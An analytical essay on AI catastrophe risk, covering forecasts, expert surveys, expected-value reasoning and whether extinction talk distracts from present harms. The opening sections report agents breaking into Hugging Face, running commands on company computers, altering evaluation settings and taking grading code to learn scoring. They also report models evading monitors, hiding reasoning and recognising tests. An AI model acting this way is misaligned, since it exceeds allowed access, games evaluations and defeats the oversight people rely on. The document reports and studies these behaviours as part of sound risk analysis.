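In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solved hard problems without visible reasoning and had become better at controlling what their reasoning showed when testers asked them to. When testers ordered models to attempt simulated escapes, recent models more often avoided detection by a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute found that no other method could yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

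These tests measured what models can do on request, not what they would do unprompted, and they used deliberately weak test environments. But a company that relies on catching bad behaviour needs to know what a model could hide, whether or not it currently has a reason to.

OpenAI found something similar in its own tests. GPT-6.2 Astra evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, and it more often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test, so a good result is less informative. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's precautions would be inadequate against a more dangerous model, but he accepts that monitors able to see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

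Researchers who test these monitoring systems by attacking them keep finding weaknesses. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system, and in October one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises uncovered several new vulnerabilities. It is encouraging that the companies allowed the tests, and they presumably fixed what was found, but the results suggest that neither company had found all the gaps itself.

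### The break-in at Hugging Face

These concerns became concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR examined the incident in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had been in contact with one another joined the attack. OpenAI says that on 19 July five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and took private code used for grading.

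METR concluded that the agents' main motive was probably to learn how the evaluation was scored, which is a far more modest aim than seizing power. It is still worrying that hundreds of agents pursued such a trivial aim by doing what would be a serious crime if a person did it. A more capable system with an equally trivial aim could do far more damage.

Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for loss of control. In this incident, the agents showed a tendency to undermine human control and obtained access that nobody had meant to give them, but they lacked the ability to stay in control, because people discovered the intrusion and ended it.

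OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Its documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and much of that growth came after the break-in. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Serious incidents still seem to be rare. After its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of model activity and found four such incidents, all already known. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports no other case of similar or worse severity. The count could be too low, because an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four, and Anthropic used its own AI to review the transcripts that the wider search flagged. Even so, a rate of about one in 120 million is good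 evidence that these models seldom act this way. It is weaker evidence about later models, or about situations that the transcripts did not cover.

### Forecasts for 2027

On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier. The update's authors all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that could replace the best human AI researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously expected it around 2030. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

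Their biggest reason was METR's study of Anthropic. If METR was right, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, which many readers had considered too fast. Lifland wrote that he was "very worried" that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

Christiano went further, Mother Jones reports, and saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. That view is an outlier even among people who mainly fear extinction from AI. The magazine found that most of them expect such extreme risks in a few years, and no one has to see them as inevitable.

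These forecasts are less independent than they look, because Lifland, Cotra and many of the others were reacting to the same METR report. That report rests on one company's data, much of it secret. If METR overestimated the acceleration, these forecasts would all be wrong for the same reason. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and at 1.3 times, the forecasts for 2027 would lose much of their support.

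Mowshowitz, who is worried about AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at less than 50%. He thinks some people have begun to treat a possibility as the expected outcome. He also argues that a plan is equally bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when superintelligence takes longer. This is sensible advice for a government that cannot tell which forecaster is right, and it favours measures that would be useful on either schedule, such as better security at AI companies.

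### Low risk today

The strongest reassurance about existing models also comes from METR. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as "low" for models up to mid-July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, notes that the company had called the same risk "very low" six months earlier.

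On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

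The review was fairly light. The reviewers relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The reviewers criticised the company sharply, so their agreement that the risk was low was probably not a courtesy.

A second review, from November, reached a similar result about the danger of AI automating its own development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

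### Why it could be urgent all the same

Both reviews cover models that existed in July, while the case for urgency is about the models that come next. Preparation should begin as soon as people learn that a disaster is probable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

METR's reason for reassurance also makes it short-lived. If the July models were low-risk mainly because they could not do very much, the risk will rise as capabilities do unless alignment and safeguards improve too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

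According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one newer internal model in August or September and another in September or October. When METR published its review in October, Anthropic therefore already had at least one model that neither the company's own rating nor METR's opinion covered.

Hubinger's position combines the two claims. A 10% chance of extinction over a decade would be about 1% a year if spread evenly. But he is worried about superintelligence, not current models, so on his view the chance is close to zero now and much higher once such a system exists. A low figure for this year is therefore consistent with his position.

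Protections take time as well. Britain is still waiting for the frontier AI law that Labour promised in 2024. If a dangerous model might be one or two years away, a law that takes three years is already late, even if today's models are safe. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at RAND, concluded that now is the time to prepare. People can agree with her without accepting the forecasts for 2027, as long as they think that the forecasts could be right and that preparation is slow.

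### What would count against urgency

Several possible observations would count against the view that the emergency has already begun, although it can seem impossible to refute because it is compatible with low risk today.

The most telling evidence against the alarmed forecasters would be a slowdown at Anthropic. If its models returned to their pre-October 2025 rate of improvement even as its researchers kept handing more of their work to AI, then AI's help with research would not be compounding as those forecasters expect. Three or four disappointing models in a row would be hard to explain away, though a single one would prove little.

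Another would be if AI systems continued to lack judgement. Many researchers think the main limit on automated research is taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. If METR's staff still found no AI-designed evaluation useful at the end of 2027, companies would probably still need human researchers to choose the direction of research, and its pace would partly depend on them.

Better oversight would weaken the case even if progress stayed fast. Suppose outside experts with full access spent months trying to get past a company's monitoring and found nothing serious, then repeated the test with each stronger model and got the same result. The company would then have a reason for confidence that did not depend on its models being weak. Urgency would also fall if governments had a tested way to slow all the leading developers at short notice, which *Pacing the Frontier* called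 for. Governments could then safely wait for clearer evidence.

A missed forecast would be stronger evidence against this view than the absence of a catastrophe, since hardly anyone expects current models to cause one. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and without a deliberate slowdown, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong, and its next forecast will deserve less weight. But a delay of one year would still leave less time than Britain has already taken without passing an AI law.

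Most of these observations depend on information that only the companies have. OpenAI argues that AI companies should have to track and report signs of recursive self-improvement. Such a rule would help sceptics as much as anyone, because some of their best evidence is the modest success of OpenAI's agents at ordinary research tasks, which is public only because OpenAI chose to release it.

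## Whether an unlikely or distant catastrophe can wait

A leader who says that AI is not an emergency may mean that catastrophe is unlikely, that it is distant, that someone is dealing with it, that citizens' worry achieves nothing, or that something else matters more. Neither low probability nor distance is enough reason by itself to wait. People insure houses that will probably never burn down and start saving for a pension 40 years before they need it.

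### Unlikely catastrophes

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price starts from the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more unlikely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks people overlook this rule partly because it has no catchy slogan, so he offers his title as one.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. Its O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, had failed because of cold weather. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the rockets, had warned his managers of a catastrophe. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours for a delay. Their managers agreed at first, then gave way under pressure from NASA.

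NASA's management told the Challenger inquiry that it aimed to have no more than 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. Engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Even at 1 in 100, an official could truthfully have told the crew that disaster was unlikely.

Price takes a stricter standard from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could destroy the species. The comparison is loose, since the aviation figure is a risk per flight and estimates for AI usually cover decades. But a 5% chance of extinction, a common answer among AI researchers, is 500,000 times as high, so the difference in units matters little.

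Borrowing from the philosopher Heather Douglas, Price also argues that the two sides of the debate carry different burdens of proof. Emergency doctors examine many healthy people because sending home one patient with a heart attack could be fatal. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price puts the heavier burden on those who want to dismiss a risk of extinction, including the journal *Nature*, because wrongly dismissing it would be far worse than wrongly investigating it. He says even experts should ask how likely they are to be wrong.

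This is a strong argument for investigating the danger, but a weaker one for any particular remedy. A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders a test before operating. In 2023 the British government found that an existential threat was highly unlikely but could not be ruled out, which was reason enough to found a testing institute. A long moratorium on frontier AI would need more justification, because a mistaken moratorium would also cause large losses.

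### What a small probability is worth

A simple formula helps to compare remedies:

expected benefit = probability × loss × share of the risk removed

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, and that some measure would remove 1% of this risk. The expected benefit is 0.001 × 8 billion × 0.01, or 80,000 lives. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, the expected benefit is 80 lives. Both figures are averages over a very small chance that the measure saves everybody and a near certainty that it saves nobody.

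Whether the measure is worthwhile depends on its cost and on what else the money could do. Suppose it costs $400 million. That is $5,000 per expected life saved if the probability of extinction is 0.1%, and $5 million if it is one in a million. Suppose also that spending the same $400 million on a present harm, such as faulty hospital software, would save 400 lives, or one per $1 million. The measure is then much the better use of the money at 0.1% and clearly the worse one at one in a million. The two uses are equally good when the chance of extinction is 1 in 200,000.

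The prices are invented, but anyone who ranks the two kinds of risk is making some such comparison, usually without stating the numbers.

People argue mostly about the probability of catastrophe, but how much of the risk a measure would remove matters just as much. Someone who thinks extinction is 50% likely has no reason to support a law that would do nothing to prevent it. Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars was really about how much of the risk could be removed.

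The formula counts only people alive today, though extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. It also counts only deaths, so a wrongful arrest or a sexual deepfake adds nothing to the total unless someone decides how to weigh it. And it gives equal value to saving 80,000 people for certain and a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving 8 billion. Many people would prefer the certain rescues, and that preference is not obviously irrational.

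### Pascal's mugging

That preference becomes much stronger when the probabilities are tiny. Philosophers illustrate this with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and threatens to kill a quadrillion people by magic if you refuse. If you put the chance that this is true at one in a trillion, multiplying the two gives 1,000 expected deaths, which is surely worse than losing a wallet. If you still hesitate, the stranger can add more victims. So anyone who follows the formula strictly will hand money to anyone who makes an extreme enough threat.

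Price's rule can be abused in the same way. If people demanded that AI cause no more expected deaths than a single flight with 200 people on board, the acceptable chance of extinction would be about 1 in 400 trillion. Nobody could show that the risk from AI, or from many other new technologies, is that low.

Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general. He replies that people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, which rules out the stranger, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply works well for deciding whether governments should take the danger seriously, because a 5% risk is too large for the objection to apply.

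It works less well for some individual efforts, because the share of the risk they remove may be tiny. Imagine a campaigner who says that a $1,000 donation would cut a 5% risk of extinction by one part in a trillion. In expectation, the donation would save 0.0004 lives if the campaigner counts only people alive today, but 500 if the campaigner also counts 10 quadrillion people who might live in the future. The case then depends entirely on an effect that nobody could measure, and the donation might just as easily raise the risk by the same amount. It is reasonable to ignore effects that small and to ask for some evidence that an effort works.

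### What experts estimate

Price's reply depends on the experts' probabilities being meaningful. The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", at 5%. One of the four wordings of the question produced a median of 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), in which Katja Grace defends the survey.

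The researchers' answers varied widely around the median. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that, among the 1,321 researchers who answered the most general version of the question, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16.2%. A government that gave every researcher's guess equal weight would use the mean in the formula, and the expected loss would be about three times as large as with the median. But a minority of very high answers accounts for much of that difference.

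Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the survey questions and declined to take part. He complained that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thinks merely asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea.

AI Impacts answers that the invitation did not mention risk, and that about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the result did not come only from people who were already very worried about AI. But this doesn't fully answer Dietterich, who left before answering anything and so isn't counted in the 95%. Someone who has hardly thought about a question may also write 5% to mean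 "not very likely".

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers in the summer of 2024 which one thing worried them most about AI, rather than asking for probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking scientists for predictions in surveys hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

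The 3% figure is compatible with a median of 5%, just as a homeowner can think a fire possible and still worry mostly about the mortgage. It reflects what was on researchers' minds but does not measure how likely they thought extinction was. The sample is also less reliable than its size suggests, since O'Donovan and colleagues received 4,260 usable responses from nearly 100,000 invitations. Grace's team heard from about 15% of the people it contacted. Both surveys predate the break-ins of 2026.

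In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, they gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. These estimates are higher than the 5% for extinction, but the threshold was much lower. More than a million deaths counted as a catastrophe, as did a loss of more than $100 billion, even if nobody died.

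Two projects also questioned superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the results of a 2022 tournament that covered extinction from any cause. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, gives separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

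| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or similar disempowerment through AI | No fixed date in the general version | Median 5% |
| *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* | Extinction from any cause | By 2100 | Median 6% (experts), 1% (superforecasters) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Experts' median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
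| Saeri and colleagues | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2025 to 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

Individual researchers' estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several alongside Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave a figure of about 50% but no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who expects governments to act could agree with Williams and still give a low overall estimate.

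### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about how fast AI will progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. An expert who changed their mind only about the pace would have to raise their estimate about twelvefold. The acceleration that METR measured in 2026 makes the slow scenario harder to believe, but it doesn't show that the rapid one will happen, because that also requires very capable robots.

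People also disagree about what kind of thing AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that had no goals of its own and could be switched off if it misbehaved, while the other saw future AI as an agent that would try to preserve itself. Only 21% of the experts knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to stay switched on and acquire resources. Experts who knew such ideas were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

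Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. This may be true, but the correlation was weak, and people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. When Field gave the experts short texts to read, their opinions hardly changed. About 10% of those he contacted responded, and some of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the study.

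Differences in values seem to matter less. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, about two-thirds of the basic disagreements were about causes or predictions, and only 11% were about values. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but the finding is encouraging because evidence can settle questions about causes more easily than questions about values.

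The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the 2022 forecasts with what had happened by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 short-term questions, so their accuracy so far gives no reason to trust either group more about the year 2100. Asking AI models does not settle the disagreement either. Kauk put the extinction question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%, with much less spread than the researchers' answers. But he warns that the models probably repeat what people have written, including earlier surveys.

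The probabilities are unreliable, and nobody should treat 5% as a measurement. But as AI Impacts points out, a government that does nothing is also acting on a guess about the future, even if the guess is unstated. The sensible course is to ask how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the decision. In the invented example above, the measure was worth its cost at any probability over 1 in 200,000. All the medians in the table are thousands of times higher, though only the first is for extinction or disempowerment through AI. A cheap and effective measure is therefore worth taking even if the experts' estimates are a hundred times too high. A measure that costs a thousand times as much needs a probability of at least 1 in 200, so the decision depends heavily on whether the superforecasters or the more worried researchers are right.

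### Distant catastrophes

A danger that is decades away can still require work today, because protections take time to put in place. Suppose a safeguard takes four years to build, and a government decides to start only when it has proof that the danger is coming. If there is a 10% chance that the danger arrives less than four years after the proof, there is a 10% chance that the safeguard won't be ready in time. This is true whether the proof arrives in 2028 or in 2050. If the government had already done two years' work, it would be exposed for two years after the proof instead of four.

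Whether preparation can wait depends on how long the warning is likely to be compared with how long the preparation takes. With AI the warning could be short, as the directors of the AI Security Institute told Burnham. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some of them expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. That could happen, but the laws would still need time to work.

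In Field's survey, 42% of the experts agreed that human-level AI (which he defined as AI better than the best scientists at research) was too far away to be worth worrying about, but 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% must have agreed with both statements. They may have had nearer catastrophes in mind, or they may have thought that specialists should prepare but other people don't need to worry, which is close to Sunak's position.

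There is also a good case for waiting. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and has a 50% chance of being designed for the wrong kind of AI system, and that two years of research would show which kind to prepare for. Waiting saves $500 million on average, which is well worth the risk if the danger is very unlikely to arrive in those two years. Early rules can also lock the wrong requirement into law. If a 2024 statute had made companies rely on reading their models' written reasoning, it would already be losing its value, because newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down.

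Some early measures, such as a duty to report incidents, do not go out of date so easily. The research that makes waiting worthwhile also has to begin now, because a government that waits without funding it will be no better informed two years later.

A more ambitious argument for waiting is that people will have several later chances to stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call these chances checkpoints in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. People could decide not to build a superintelligence, or refuse to give it weapons. It would depend on them for electricity and computer chips until the whole economy was automated. They could also turn it off. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI was trying to exterminate them, and would shut down the computers. By 2023, however, he considered AI an existential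 risk, mainly because of misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. By definition it would be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it might earn money on financial markets or persuade people to supply what it needed. They assume a great deal about a system that nobody has seen, and even a superintelligence would need time to build power stations and chip factories. Still, the safest checkpoint to rely on is the earliest one, the decision whether to build the system at all. It is useful only if governments can tell when they have reached it and can stop every company that wants to continue. Both take years to arrange, so even people who trust checkpoints have reason to start early.

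### Discounting the future

Economists usually give a future benefit less weight than the same benefit today. At a discount rate of d a year, a loss L that occurs after t years counts as

L / (1 + d)^t

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss in ten years counts for 74% of its full value and a loss in a century for only 5%. Over longer periods the results become strange. The death of 8 billion people in 500 years would count for about as much as the death of 3,000 people today.

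Discounting future money makes sense because a dollar invested now will be worth more later, and because people in the future will probably be richer and need it less. Neither reason makes a person's life less valuable because they live later. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments merely because they are later is ethically indefensible. Allowing for the chance that a distant danger never arrives is reasonable, but the probability in the formula already does this, so the discount rate should not do it again.

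Discounting hardly matters in this dispute, because many of the people who fear an AI catastrophe expect it within about ten years, if it comes. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a ten-year delay reduces an expected benefit of 80,000 lives to about 60,000. Anyone who rejects a measure because the danger is "long-term" must therefore be relying on another reason, such as a low probability of catastrophe or doubts about whether the measure would work.

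### Preparation, worry and other priorities

The claim that someone is dealing with the risk depends on how much the preparations achieve. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to repeat their estimates, this time assuming that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. For AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, it fell by eight percentage points, to 9%. It remained at least 5% for all 24 risks.

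These answers suggest that ordinary precautions are well worth taking, since they might remove nearly half of the largest risk, but that a minister who has taken them should not claim the problem is solved. The answers are only a rough guide, because the experts may have imagined quite different precautions. They also made their estimates before the incidents of summer 2026.

The same experts lend some support to the claim that citizens' worry achieves nothing. They rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but gave members of the public only minimal to moderate responsibility for dealing with them because, as one expert put it, such people lack "agency and systemic leverage". They assigned the most responsibility to governments and developers of general-purpose AI.

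Lying awake is therefore unlikely to make any model safer. But Saeri and colleagues point out that a company that slows down for safety bears the cost itself while everyone else shares the benefit. Companies in that position need outside pressure, which usually means regulation, and elected governments regulate more readily when voters ask for it. It is fair to tell people that sleepless nights are useless, but telling them that the subject is none of their business would remove public pressure, one of the few things that could change the companies' incentives.

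The last claim, that something else matters more, is the hardest to judge in general because it depends on where one more dollar or official would do the most good, not on which problem is worse overall. The first ten specialists who test frontier models for dangerous abilities may achieve more than the thousandth inspector of hiring software, but the reverse could be true in a country with a large testing institute and no inspectors. Trump's fear of losing to China may likewise outweigh the case for a particular safety rule, but to know that, someone has to estimate how much the rule would slow American companies and how much risk it would remove.

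Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, set out a position of this kind on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they want the debate to concentrate on holding people accountable for AI. Their position is compatible with all of Price's argument if accountability also reduces the larger risks.

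### Attempts to dissolve the choice

Several writers think it is a mistake to choose between near and distant risks. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the two sets of issues, and the two communities of researchers who study them, are much more connected than they seem. One connection is path dependence, which means that decisions about a technology today can narrow the decisions available later. For example, if hospitals, banks and ministries come to depend on a system that nobody can inspect, a later government may find it too disruptive to switch off. A rule about inspection would then protect today's patients and also keep it possible to switch the system off later.

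Because time and money are limited, Price wants a coordinated approach, so that specialists in one kind of risk do not waste effort by ignoring the other. He cites Henrik Sætra and John Danaher for similar points. An incident-reporting system is an obvious thing to share, since building separate ones for discrimination and loss of control would be wasteful. This approach saves money where the two kinds of work overlap, but it does not show how to divide the remaining budget between them.

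In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. Most writers have the decisive kind in mind, a single overwhelming event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, build up until they pass a critical threshold. For example, fake videos might destroy trust in elections, cyberattacks might weaken hospitals and banks, and automation might impoverish millions of people. A society might survive any one of these, but together they could leave it unable to recover from a shock it would once have withstood.

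If Kasirzadeh is right, some present harms are early stages of an existential risk, and delaying action on them would be a mistake even for someone who cares only about extinction. The idea is plausible, since institutions do weaken gradually. But nobody knows the threshold at which such damage becomes existential, and without one, people could call almost any harm existential. The argument is most convincing for harms that damage a society's ability to notice and correct its mistakes, such as attacks on elections, courts or critical computer systems, and much less convincing for a chatbot's bad recipe advice. It also gives no reason to think a single decisive catastrophe is less likely, since a country with honest elections and secure hospitals could still lose control of a superintelligence.

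Some trade-offs therefore remain. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of training data. Someone worried mainly about discrimination may want developers to spend heavily on removing biased and offensive material, while someone worried about a superintelligence may expect that work to do nothing against the danger they fear. Holding back a model for a year might give researchers time to find a dangerous flaw, but patients would also wait a year for any treatment the model helped to discover. A legislature with time for one AI bill has to decide whether to deal first with faulty decisions about loans and benefits or with the training of frontier models, unless it can write a duty, such as incident reporting, that covers both.

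## Whether talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms

Present harms and future catastrophe can compete for time or money, and some critics argue that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. This claim is called the distraction hypothesis. The probability of extinction is guesswork, but researchers can look for evidence of distraction in what people have already done.

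### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis is that present harms receive less attention than they would if people talked less about extinction. Nobody can observe how much they would have received, and comparing shares or totals over time can mislead. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI, including $8 million on present harms. After a year of headlines about extinction, it spends $20 million, including $10 million on present harms. Their share has fallen from 80% to 50%, but they receive $2 million more. The headlines reduced funding for present harms by $2 million if the foundation would otherwise have spent $12 million on them, but raised it by $2 million if the foundation would have stayed at $8 million.

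One version of the hypothesis is that people who read about extinction worry less about biased software. Another is that funders, researchers and governments do less about present harms than they otherwise would. Either could be true without the other. For example, voters might care as much as ever about wrongful benefit decisions while a ministry moves its only AI engineers to testing for biological weapons.

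Even if talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, it may still be justified if the danger is real.

### Three experiments with headlines

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of catastrophe draws individuals' attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants and preregistered 69 hypotheses, recording them before the experiments so that they could not choose convenient ones afterwards.

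Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024. Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 recruited 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential threats from AI. A second group read about immediate dangers and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups.

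Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. They decided that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in Study 2 they asked separately about its likelihood within ten years and its impact. In Study 3, they asked all three questions.

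The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows how they affected ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
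| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because anyone who tests many hypotheses will find some large results by chance.

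Only one result points towards distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Study 3 had more participants and found a slight, non-significant rise, so the drop in Study 2 was probably chance. However, Study 3 was not an exact repeat because it included no British participants.

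Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, but thought the two would have about the same impact. That is strange if they took extinction literally. They may have given a high score to anything serious, and a ten-point scale can hardly show that one harm is a million times worse than another.

The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people dismiss present harms. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, or about the public after the break-ins of 2026. Ratings also miss one kind of distraction, because someone may rate the harm from biased hiring software eight out of ten in a survey but never think about it at other times or mention it to a member of parliament.

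Committed campaigners may also differ from ordinary readers. Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risk. When asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter" (Silva, 2026, *Whose Safety?*).

Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who regards AI as a normal technology, admitted in response to Hoes and Gilardi's results that he had been wrong about distraction. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He did not think institutions had been distracted either, because since 2023 people working on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. His admission carries some weight because he remains sceptical about extinction, but the experiments provide no evidence about institutions.

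### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument from newspaper articles, blogs and interviews. In their version, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for self-regulation;
- it helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
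- it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so Swoboda and colleagues ask whether the premises are true. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so he has an interest in the answer.)

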